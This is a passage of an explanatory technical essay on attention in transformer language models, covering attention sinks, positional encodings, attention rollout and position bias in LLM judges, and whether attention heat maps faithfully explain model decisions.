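# Attention to early tokens in transformers, and whether attention weights explain model decisions

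## Attention weights, token order and what counts as an explanation

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers. To update its representation of a token, a transformer uses an operation called attention, which takes a weighted average of information from that token and others. The weights in this average are called attention weights. Each is between 0 and 1, and the weights for each update sum to 1. Anyone with access to a model's internals can record the weights and draw them as a heat map, with darker cells for larger weights. Many people have read such maps as a record of what the model based its answer on. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of attention in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that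 introduced the transformer.

Language models now often judge other models' output. Suppose a user gives a model a question and two answers, asks which answer is better, and the model picks the first. The user swaps the answers, and the model again picks whichever comes first. A heat map of the attention weights at the moment of the verdict is darkest over the opening tokens of the prompt. Does this map show that the model chose the first answer because it attended to the beginning of the prompt?

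The order in which answers appear can change a model's verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), four small open models judged 100 pairs of answers. Repeating a pair in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the model. Any such change counts as order sensitivity. Position bias is narrower, because it requires a systematic preference for content based on its position. It is called primacy when it favours early content and recency when it favours late content.

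*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) models position bias with two parameters. θ is how strongly a judge favours answer A for its content, and β is how strongly it favours whichever answer comes first. The log-odds of choosing A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B does. With θ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, and with ties ignored, the judge picks A 80% of the time when A is first and 35% of the time when it is second, so the likely verdict flips. With θ = 1 and the same β, it picks A 95% and 73% of the time, so A is the likely winner in either order. Position bias therefore does not always change the likely verdict, and testing only one order cannot distinguish it from a preference for the content.

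β does not always have the same sign, either. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the parties in legal disputes changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro favoured the first party, while Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes the same split among models that choose a score from a list.

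### How a transformer computes attention

The network holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. An attention head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value vector. The query of the token due for an update, token i, meets the key of each token j on which it may draw. Their dot product, divided by the square root of the key's length d so that scores do not grow with the size of the vectors, is the score:

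sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

A function called softmax turns the scores into shares, and the head's output is the average of the value vectors under those shares:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

In this example, a text has three tokens, and attention updates the third. The scores and value vectors are invented.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
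|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (2, 0) | (0.18, 0) |

The output is the sum of the last column, about (0.25, 0.98). Token 1 receives two thirds of the weight but contributes the least to the output.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, then joins their outputs and passes them through one more matrix. Each head produces its own attention map, so a model has no single one. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models examined in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 28 layers of 24 heads and so produces 672 maps for a single prompt. A single heat map therefore shows either one of these maps or an average of several.

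After the attention step, each layer applies a feed-forward network to every position separately. A residual connection around each of these two steps adds the step's input to its output, so a token's representation also travels past the step unchanged. A heat map of attention weights does not show this path. It also does not show that, from the second layer on, the vector at position 40 already contains information from other positions. A large weight on position 40 in layer 20 therefore applies to this mixture, not to the fortieth token alone.

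Models that write text from left to right also need a causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The network sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero. The first token can attend only to itself, with weight 1. With three tokens, a head that spread its weight evenly would give the first token 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second and 1/3 from the third, an average of 0.61, while the last would average 0.11. A map can therefore be dark on the left even if no head scores the opening tokens higher than the others.

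### Where order comes in

Without a causal mask or positional encodings, attention doesn't take token order into account, because it computes sums, and a sum is the same whatever the order of its terms. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same three output vectors in a different order. This property is called permutation equivariance, and the causal mask breaks it, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains.

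Most models add a positional encoding, which marks each token's position. Absolute encodings give each position its own vector, which the network adds to the token's vector before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues built these vectors from sines and cosines, and found that learned vectors gave nearly identical results.

*Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) introduced ALiBi, which biases attention towards recent tokens by subtracting from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The penalty per token of distance, called the slope, differs by head, and in a model with eight heads it ranges from 1/2 down to 1/256. At the steepest slope, a token ten places back loses 5 points of score, which cuts its weight relative to the current token by a factor of about 150. At the gentlest slope, the same distance reduces it by about 4%.

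Su, Lu and colleagues introduced rotary position embedding (RoPE) in *RoFormer* (2021), and it is the most common choice today according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026). RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the difference between their rotation angles, so for a given query and key, the score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they are in the text. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key that makes the weight largest at exactly that distance. RoPE therefore does not guarantee the decay of dependence with distance that Su and colleagues ascribed to it.

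A language model with a causal mask can learn token order without positional encodings. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model of this kind. It reached a perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token; lower is better) of 13.10, against 13.05 for the same model with learned positions. Shuffling the earlier tokens raised its average loss on the next token from about 4 to about 11, so it was using their order. A model without a causal mask, trained to fill in missing words, had a perplexity of 147.18 without the encoding and 4.06 with it. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede each one.

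### Weight, influence and choice

Attention weight, influence and choice are easy to confuse. An attention weight is the share of one token's update that comes from another token in one head. Influence is how much the model's output changes when someone removes or alters an input token. The choice is the model's final answer, such as A or B.

The three-token example shows how they differ. If its two output numbers represent the support for A and for B, the model picks B at (0.25, 0.98). Token 1 has two thirds of the weight, but changing its value vector from (0.1, 0) to (0, 0.1) moves the output only to (0.18, 1.05). Removing token 1 leaves the other two to share all the weight, and the output jumps to (0.54, 2.92). Token 1 therefore affects the output mainly by taking weight that would otherwise go to the other tokens, and its content hardly matters. The model picks B in all three cases.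 Token 3 has only 9% of the weight, but if its value vector were (12, 0) instead of (2, 0), the output would be (1.15, 0.98) and the model would pick A.

Something close to this happens in trained models. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) examined BERT, an earlier transformer without a causal mask, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. They compared each weight with the length of the vector it multiplies, which is the value vector after the head's output matrix. The separator, a marker placed between two passages, received very large weights, but its vectors were short and tended to be shorter where the weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). The two factors largely cancelled out. This fits an earlier finding they cite, that changing the weights on the separator barely affected BERT's predictions. In left-to-right language models, the first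 token often behaves similarly. Researchers call a token that draws very large weights whatever its content an attention sink.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between the faithfulness and the plausibility of an explanation. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what led the model to its output, and plausibility is how much it convinces a human reader. To show how much the two can differ, they imagine a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these maps than without them, because a sensible-looking map would signal a correct answer, but the maps would not show how the model reached that answer.

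The judge's heat map is plausible, partly because to attend to something in ordinary English is to take it into consideration. But an attention weight has no sign, so a large weight on the first answer is as compatible with its mistakes lowering its score as with its strengths raising it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) gives an example from a sentiment classifier. Attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, unlike every other method tested. All the methods marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only two, neither based on attention weights, showed that it counted against a positive verdict.

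Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered. Researchers can test that claim by erasing the supposedly important parts and seeing whether the decision changes. Asking people whether the map looks right measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, so they ask how faithful it is. That seems the sensible standard for attention weights, since researchers have argued since 2019 about whether they explain model decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the available tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models, so how to measure the degree remains unsettled.

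### Two claims about order and attention

There is a strong argument that order information enters a transformer through its attention layers, but this is a different claim from saying that large attention weights on early tokens cause the model's decisions. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the components one by one. The feed-forward networks, the normalisation steps and the matrices that produce queries, keys and values all treat a given vector the same way at every position, so order effects can come only from the causal mask and the positional encoding. Absolute encodings are a slight exception to the claim about attention layers, because they enter the token vectors before the first attention layer. Even then, only attention moves information between positions, so the order of two answers can affect the verdict at the end of the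 prompt only through attention.

This argument does not concern the size of the weights on early tokens. When the judge compares two answers, the causal mask lets tokens in the second answer draw on the first, but not the reverse. Swapping the answers therefore changes which one the model represents using information from the other. The verdict could depend on that asymmetry, carried to the end of the prompt by modest weights on late tokens, while the opening tokens receive most of the weight in both orders and pass on almost nothing. The attention layers would then carry all the order information, and the heat map would be dark at the start, but the dark region would play no part in the judge's preference.

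Position bias varies in direction between models, which is another reason for caution. If most language models share the causal mask, and some favour the first option while others favour the last, the mask alone cannot determine which option a model favours. The researchers interviewed in MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* acknowledge that training data may also contribute to the bias.

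An internal signal that accompanies a model's choice did not necessarily cause it. Shaik and colleagues used the judge's internal state just before its verdict to predict whether swapping the answers would flip that verdict. Their predictions had moderate to fairly good accuracy, depending on the model, but they explicitly decline to infer that the model uses the information they decoded. The same caution applies to attention weights. To show that heavy weights on early tokens cause a preference for the first answer, one would have to change only those weights and find that the preference changes too.

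## What attention maps of trained models show

The term "attention sink" comes from an engineering problem. A language model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation the cache outgrows the memory. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of limiting the cache to 1,024 tokens, using Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. When the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity was 5,158, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5,000 equally likely tokens. When the cache held the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, the perplexity was 5.40.

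The four tokens did not have to be the original ones, since the perplexity was 5.60 when Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four linebreaks. Their attention maps suggest why. In Llama-2-7B, the first two layers mostly attend to recent tokens, but from the third layer on, the heads put heavy weight on the first token, whatever it is. If that token is deleted, the softmax redistributes its weight among the others, as in the three-token example, and the weights no longer resemble those in normal use. The collapse shows that the model needs some token to take up this weight, but not that it was using the book's opening words to predict what came 60,000 tokens later.

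The damage from losing the first tokens also varied widely between models. Perplexity rose from 12 to 18 in Falcon-7B but from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 when it kept none of its first tokens, 11.88 when it kept one and 9.59 when it kept four.

### Counting sinks

A model has hundreds of heads, too many to inspect by eye. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, therefore proposed a count. For each head, they average the weight that a token receives from itself and from every later token. For the first token of a text with T tokens, this average is

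m₁ = (1/T) Σᵢ αᵢ₁

A head has a sink at the first token if m₁ exceeds a threshold, for which they chose 0.3. The sink rate is the percentage of heads, over all layers, that pass. Here are three invented heads and a text of four tokens:

| Head | Weight on token 1 from tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Average | Above 0.3? | Above 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.85 | yes | yes |
| B | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.52 | yes | no |
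| C | 1, 0.08, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.28 | no | no |

The sink rate is 67% with a threshold of 0.3 and 33% with a threshold of 0.6. Head B spreads its weight evenly and has no preference for the first token. It passes the lower threshold only because the text is so short. Gu and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens, over which an even head would average 0.07. They measured these rates:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
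|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The rates stay high even for random tokens, which form no meaningful opening. The zeros in the last column arise because, when every token is the same, attention averages identical value vectors and produces that same vector whatever the weights. RoPE changes only the weights, so it cannot make the copies differ. The weight therefore spreads over all the copies instead of concentrating on the first. GPT2-XL adds a separate vector for each position, which keeps its first token distinct.

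LLaMA2-7B has a sink rate of 92% before chat training and 93% after, so chat training does not create the sinks. Gu and colleagues also found sinks in a small model, a version of Pythia with 14 million parameters.

Some models place a special marker, the BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token, at the start of every input. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that removing this marker lowered the sink rate from 94% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B, but from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. In the Llama model, whichever token comes first becomes a sink, while in the Mistral model the sink depends on the marker itself. Their averages also imply that, without the marker, almost no head in the first two layers of Llama 3.1 8B has a sink at the first token, while about 95% of heads in the remaining layers do. Xiao and colleagues' maps of Llama-2-7B show the same change after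 the second layer.

### Length and threshold

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They found that the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, and falls more steeply when the threshold is high. Part of this dependence on length comes from the causal mask. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see gives the first token an average weight of 0.52 in a text of 4 tokens, 0.21 in one of 16 and 0.07 in one of 64. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) avoid most of this effect by leaving out attention from the first 16 tokens. They count a sink as formed when at least half the heads in a layer have an average above 0.3. In Qwen3 this happened at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40.

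Sink mass is the average attention weight on the first token over all heads and all later tokens, and it requires no threshold. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) uses this term and cites a model with 15 billion parameters in which sink mass was 46.7% overall and 83% in one layer. The paper takes 1/T as the even share of attention over T tokens, so a sink mass of 0.5 over 160 tokens would be 80 times the even share. But the causal mask raises the average even share to about 0.03, so the correct factor is about 17, which is still large.

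*Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives another definition. A token is a sink if the total weight it receives exceeds some multiple of the average, such as 1,000 times. The weights each token assigns sum to 1, so the average total received is also 1, and no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can contain a sink at that threshold. A sink rate means little without the text length, the threshold and whether the input began with a BOS token.

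### A very large state with small keys and values

The first token also has an unusual hidden state, which is the vector that passes from one layer to the next. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the roughly 40,000 numbers that make up the hidden states of a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B and found a median magnitude of 0.2 and a maximum of 2,622. They call a number a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four massive activations per text, always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or linebreak. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and keep almost the same value until layer 30.

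These values hardly depend on the text. Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages over 100 texts, and the model's perplexity stayed at 5.47. When they set the same few values to zero, the perplexity became infinite. More recent models have massive activations too. In Gemma 3 they exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the onset of massive activations to a single input channel of one feed-forward network.

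In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state is far longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are much shorter. This is possible because each layer normalises a hidden state, dividing it by the root mean square of its entries, before multiplying it by the key and value matrices. For example, if a vector has 4,096 entries, one of them 2,000 and the rest 0.2, the root mean square is 31.25, so the large entry becomes 64 and the others about 0.006. If all the entries were 0.2, each would become 1. Normalisation therefore removes the extra length and leaves a vector that points almost entirely along one axis, with nearly everything specific to the token gone. The learned matrices turn that direction into a short key and a short value vector.

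A short key can still draw a large weight, because a dot product also depends on the angle θ between the two vectors:

q · k = |q| |k| cos θ

If the query has length 10, a key of length 2 with a cosine of 0.8 scores 16 before the division by √d, while a key of length 8 with a cosine of 0.05 scores only 4. Gu and colleagues found that the first token scores high because of the angle between its key and the query. Since the first token's value vectors are short, a head can put most of its weight there and add very little to its output, much as BERT's heads do with the separator token.

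### Other sinks and other architectures

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that some heads in Gemma-3-4B concentrate on the first token, while others attend almost only to the current token, spread their weight evenly, or have a few scattered peaks.

Sinks also occur later in a text. Massive activations in LLaMA2-13B appear only at the first token, but Sun and colleagues found them in Mistral-7B at punctuation marks and at words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of". Attention concentrates on those tokens as well. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports 500 primary and 684 secondary sinks in Qwen3-8B-Base, 500 primary and 203,789 secondary sinks in Qwen3-32B, and no secondary sinks in Llama 3.1 8B.

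Su and colleagues' survey lists sinks at BERT's opening marker and separator, and at background patches in models that process images. But sinks are not inevitable. Peng and colleagues note that some models' sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to recent tokens, have no sink at position zero. In a 15-billion-parameter model that Rizwan and colleagues cite, a gate on the output of attention, which lets a head contribute nothing, cut the weight on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

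A similar pattern appears in Mamba, an architecture without attention weights. Mamba reads a text from left to right and updates a running state. Each output can be rewritten as a sum of the earlier inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, and these coefficients form a "hidden attention" matrix. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) computed such matrices for Falcon-Mamba-7B in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*. They treated each channel as a head, sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in every layer and kept the threshold of 0.3. The share of channels with a sink at the first token rose with depth, and the first token dominated in the last layers.

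I would not compare the size of this effect with the rates for transformers, though.

Mamba's coefficients can be negative and do not sum to 1, so a value of 0.3 does not represent a 30% share of the total. The texts were also only 16 tokens long.

### A preference for early items

A preference for early content would mean more weight on the first of several documents or answers than on the later ones, which is different from a sink. The sink rate cannot detect this preference because it does not measure how a head distributes the rest of its weight. In most prompts, a marker or an instruction comes before the first item, so the first token is not part of that item.

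In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026) measured the attention weight on whole items in a list and found that models attend more to the first and last items than to those in the middle, a pattern they call an attention basin. In the study's preprint, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and InternLM families. For each document in a prompt, they averaged the weight its tokens received from the question's tokens. All ten models showed the basin.

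The basin vanished when Yi and colleagues ran the documents together by removing punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". They conclude that models recognise the documents as a set and attend more to those at the beginning and end. Another possible explanation is that punctuation marks, which are attention sinks in some of these models, had raised the average attention to the outer documents.

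Yi and colleagues then used the basin to reorder prompts. They measured how much weight each position receives on average, and put the most relevant item where the weight is highest, the second most relevant where it is second highest, and so on. They tested this on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and on MultiWOZ, where a model has to keep track of a user's requests in a dialogue. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the ten models for the first two tasks and over two versions of the data for MultiWOZ:

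| Order of items | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 | 45.62 |
| Most relevant first | 42.63 | 32.85 | 46.36 |
| Most relevant last | 43.55 | 34.50 | 46.92 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 | 46.79 |
| Matched to attention | 44.72 | 34.72 | 47.20 |

The gain over a random order is about two percentage points. Putting the most relevant item last achieves much of that gain without any attention map. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, this rule comes within 0.22 points of the attention-based order. Putting the best items at both ends, which a basin would seem to favour, does slightly worse there than a random order.

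Yi and colleagues also offer a proof that more attention weight on the right document raises the probability of the right answer. But they assume that the document's value vector points exactly towards that answer, which is much of what they need to show. Reordering the documents cannot supply the missing evidence, because it changes the distance between each document and the question, and which documents can attend to which others, as well as the attention weights.

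Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, had already found the same shape in Vicuna-7B, and they did change the attention weights directly. They gave the model 20 documents, one containing the answer, and studied the questions it got wrong when that document was in tenth place. The first and last documents received the most attention, even after shuffling. In 74% of 712 cases, the document whose wording was closest to the model's response was in the half with more attention. Hsieh and colleagues caution that this correlation is not necessarily causal.

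One study models the attention weight on a document as the sum of the document's relevance and a bias that depends on its position. To remove the bias, the study puts the same dummy document in each position and subtracts the weight it receives there from the real document's weight. Suppose the first document gets 0.05 and the tenth 0.03, while the dummy gets 0.04 and 0.01 in those positions. The corrected weights are 0.01 and 0.02, so the tenth document now ranks higher. When the answer was in the middle of 20 documents, the three documents with the most raw attention included the right one 21% of the time, only slightly more than the 15% expected from picking three at random. With corrected weights, the top three included it 68% of the time.

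Hsieh and colleagues then rescaled the weights inside the model to follow these corrected values. When the answer was in the middle, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points across two models and two sets of questions. This is better evidence than a map or a reordering, because it changes the weights without changing the text. The rescaling keeps the total weight on the documents constant, so it takes nothing directly from the opening tokens that precede them. The improvement therefore came from moving weight between documents rather than from weakening the sink.

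A dark region over the opening tokens therefore doesn't explain why the judge prefers the first of two answers. It would be more relevant to compare the average attention weight on each answer, in both orders. Even this comparison would omit the value vectors and whether the information counted for or against an answer. A model with a weaker sink also won't necessarily have less position bias. Rizwan and colleagues trained four small models, each with about a million parameters, and found that sink mass, massive activations and position bias varied independently.

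## What the mathematics predicts from masking, residual connections and positional encodings

Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in 2020 to estimate how much of each input token reaches each output. The method multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, so it follows how information mixes through the whole network, which a single attention map does not show. Much of the theory of position bias concerns the product of these matrices, so it helps to calculate one by hand.

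### Rollout on four tokens

If a transformer has two layers with one head each, and every token attends equally to all the tokens it can see, the causal mask determines every attention weight. With four tokens, token 1 gives a weight of 1 to itself, token 2 gives 1/2 to each of the first two tokens, token 3 gives 1/3 to each of the first three, and token 4 gives 1/4 to each of the four.

After the first layer, token 1 makes up all of the vector at position 1, half of the vector at position 2, a third of the one at position 3 and a quarter of the one at position 4. In the second layer, token 4 takes a quarter of each of these vectors. The calculation for the other tokens is the same, except that tokens 2, 3 and 4 are missing from the vectors before them:

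Token 1: 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 25/48

Token 2: 1/4 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 13/48

Token 3: 1/4 × (1/3 + 1/4) = 7/48

Token 4: 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/48

More than half of the final vector comes from token 1, although token 4's attention weight on token 1 was never more than a quarter. Token 1 contributes more than the other tokens because its content can reach the final vector by more routes. This is not an attention sink, since no head scores token 1 above the others. In *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, Lee and Clark (2026) call the indirect routes between two tokens their runway. Here, 10/48 of the final vector is content from token 1 that arrives through tokens 2 and 3. Lowering token 4's weight on token 1 would not remove the content from token 1 that is already mixed into the vectors at positions 2 and 3.

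Now add residual connections, and suppose that each layer's output is half attention and half the unchanged input. A signal then skips both attention steps with a share of 1/4, passes through exactly one of them with a share of 1/2, and passes through both with a share of 1/4:

| Attention steps | Share | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
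| One | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 25/48 | 13/48 | 7/48 | 3/48 |
| Weighted total | 1 | 49/192 | 37/192 | 31/192 | 75/192 |

The total is U-shaped, with values of 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. Two layers, a mask and a residual connection are enough to produce this shape, without positional encoding, training or a preference for particular content.

### Depth and the first token

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves how the first of these calculations behaves as the number of layers grows. The theorem covers a network made only of single-head attention layers, without residual connections, feed-forward networks or positional encodings. In such a network, the final vector is exactly a sum of the input vectors, each multiplied by its rollout share and then by a matrix that is the same for all positions.

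They make two assumptions. The query and key matrices must stay below some fixed size in every layer, and so must the running product of the value matrices. Given a causal mask and a text of fixed length, the rollout of every token onto token 1 then tends to 1 as layers accumulate. For any later position j, the rollout after t further layers is at most

C (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1.

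The proof uses the fact that softmax weights are always positive. Bounded matrices produce bounded scores, so every permitted attention weight is at least some ε > 0. In each layer, a token at position j or later therefore places at least (j − 1)ε of its attention on positions before j, and the mask prevents later content from entering those earlier positions. The share of content from position j and beyond therefore shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every layer, and token 1's share approaches 100%. In the four-token example, token 1's share is 52% after two layers, 92% after five and 99.7% after ten.

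The theorem guarantees the collapse but only loosely bounds its speed. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ε cannot exceed 0.001, because the last token's weights sum to 1. After 30 layers, the bound therefore guarantees token 1 at most about 3% of the rollout. Equal attention would give it more than 99.99%, whereas heads that mostly attend to the current token could come close to the guaranteed minimum. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes the same dependence for mixing in general, with tokens blending quickly when attention is even and slowly when it is sharp. The collapse in the four-token example is therefore faster than it would be with sharper attention.

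Wu and colleagues extended the result to two other masks. With a sliding window, the rollout still collapses onto the first token, because that token's content passes forward from window to window. The guaranteed rate of collapse is slower when the window is small. With a prefix mask, where all tokens can attend to the first K, the rollout converges on those K tokens together, and each keeps a share. The rollout therefore converges on the positions that every token can attend to, directly or through other tokens.

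Wu and colleagues connect this to attention sinks, but rollout can collapse onto token 1 even when no token is a sink, as the example shows.

### The pull of positional encodings

ALiBi's penalty on distant tokens works against this drift towards the beginning. Wu and colleagues asked which effect wins over several layers. Suppose the network has t + 1 layers, the slope of the penalty is m, and a token lies x places back. Up to constant factors, its rollout is the product of two terms:

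(number of routes) × (penalty) = C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx)

The C here is the binomial coefficient. Content can cover the distance x in one long step or several short ones, and the penalties along any route add up to the same mx. The penalty therefore falls steadily with distance, but the number of routes rises, and it rises faster in deeper networks. The product peaks at a distance of about

x* = t / (e^m − 1)

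With the steepest and gentlest slopes of an eight-head ALiBi model, the peak lies at these distances:

| Slope | 12 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 17 tokens | 72 tokens |
| 1/256 | about 2,800 tokens | about 12,000 tokens |

If the text is shorter than the distance in the table, the estimate peaks at the text's first token. A model with many heads combines all the slopes, so no single row of the table describes it. The constant factors could also shift the peak in a particular network.

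The effect is visible even with four tokens. With a slope of 1/2 and otherwise equal scores, the last token's weights after one layer are 0.10, 0.17, 0.28 and 0.46, a clear preference for recent tokens. Adding a second layer removes nearly all of this preference and gives a rollout of 0.26, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.21.

For RoPE the pull towards recent tokens is much weaker. Wu and colleagues first consider a model that uses only the slowest-rotating pair of numbers, which turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. They also assume that queries and keys point in nearly the same direction before the rotation. Attention weights then fall off roughly as

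e^(−c x² θ²)

where θ is the rotation per token and c is a constant that they leave unspecified. With c = 1, a distance of 1,000 tokens lowers the weight by only 1%, far less than ALiBi's steepest slope does within ten. The combined estimate for 12 layers peaks about 23,000 tokens back, so in most prompts the mask would win. The assumption about directions matters, because Barbero and colleagues proved that a suitable key can make RoPE favour any chosen distance. Wu and colleagues' result covers the case in which content has not set up such a preference.

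In experiments with small trained networks, greater depth strengthened the bias towards early items, but the training data may also have contributed to that bias.

### Residual connections and the test on trained models

Trained models do not show the complete collapse that the attention-only theorem predicts. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the mismatch to the missing residual connections. They replace each layer's attention matrix A with

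R = (1 − α) I + α A

The identity matrix I maps each token to itself, and the mixing weight α is the share of the layer's output that comes from attention. Unlike the attention weights αᵢⱼ, α applies to a whole layer. Abnar and Zuidema set it to one half in every layer, as in the example above, while Herasimchyk and colleagues measure it separately for each layer.

Three factors provably affect the last token's rollout. Each additional layer under a causal mask moves it towards earlier positions or leaves it unchanged. A smaller α moves it towards later positions, because more content stays where it was. A positional encoding that favours recent tokens also moves it towards later positions. In the example, adding a second layer raises token 1's share from 1/4 to 25/48. Adding half-strength residual connections then lowers it to 49/192, and adding ALiBi with a slope of 1/2 instead lowers it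 to about the same value.

The proofs assume that, for any cutoff k, a later token gives the first k positions no more of its attention than an earlier token does. A head that spreads its attention equally satisfies this, but one that looks up a name at the start of a prompt when the name recurs 300 tokens later may not. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore apply the assumption to attention averaged over heads and many texts. They found violations in at most one in a million comparisons for ALiBi models and 0.42% for RoPE models, always by tiny amounts. The three forces describe a model's average tendency, so a single prompt can depart from it.

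Whether the rollout collapses depends on the sum of the mixing weights over all layers. If this sum would grow without limit in an ever deeper network, token 1 eventually takes everything. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep a share, provided that no single layer wipes it out. Suppose the mixing weights in the four-token example were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The last token would keep about 42% of its own rollout however many layers followed. With a constant α the sum grows forever, so residual connections alone delay the collapse but do not prevent it. After ten layers of equal attention, the example looks like this:

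| Mixing weight | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connections) | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.682 |

The U-shape disappears at the fifth layer when α = 0.5, but is still there after ten layers when α = 0.05. For real models, which have a finite number of layers, the theorem is useful because it identifies the total amount of mixing as the quantity to look at.

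Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared rollout with measured influence in ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, five with ALiBi and five with RoPE. They tested each model on three collections of text, for 30 settings in total. Their main measure of influence is how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responds to a small change in each input token's vector, averaged over many texts of 256 tokens. The discrepancy between two profiles is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

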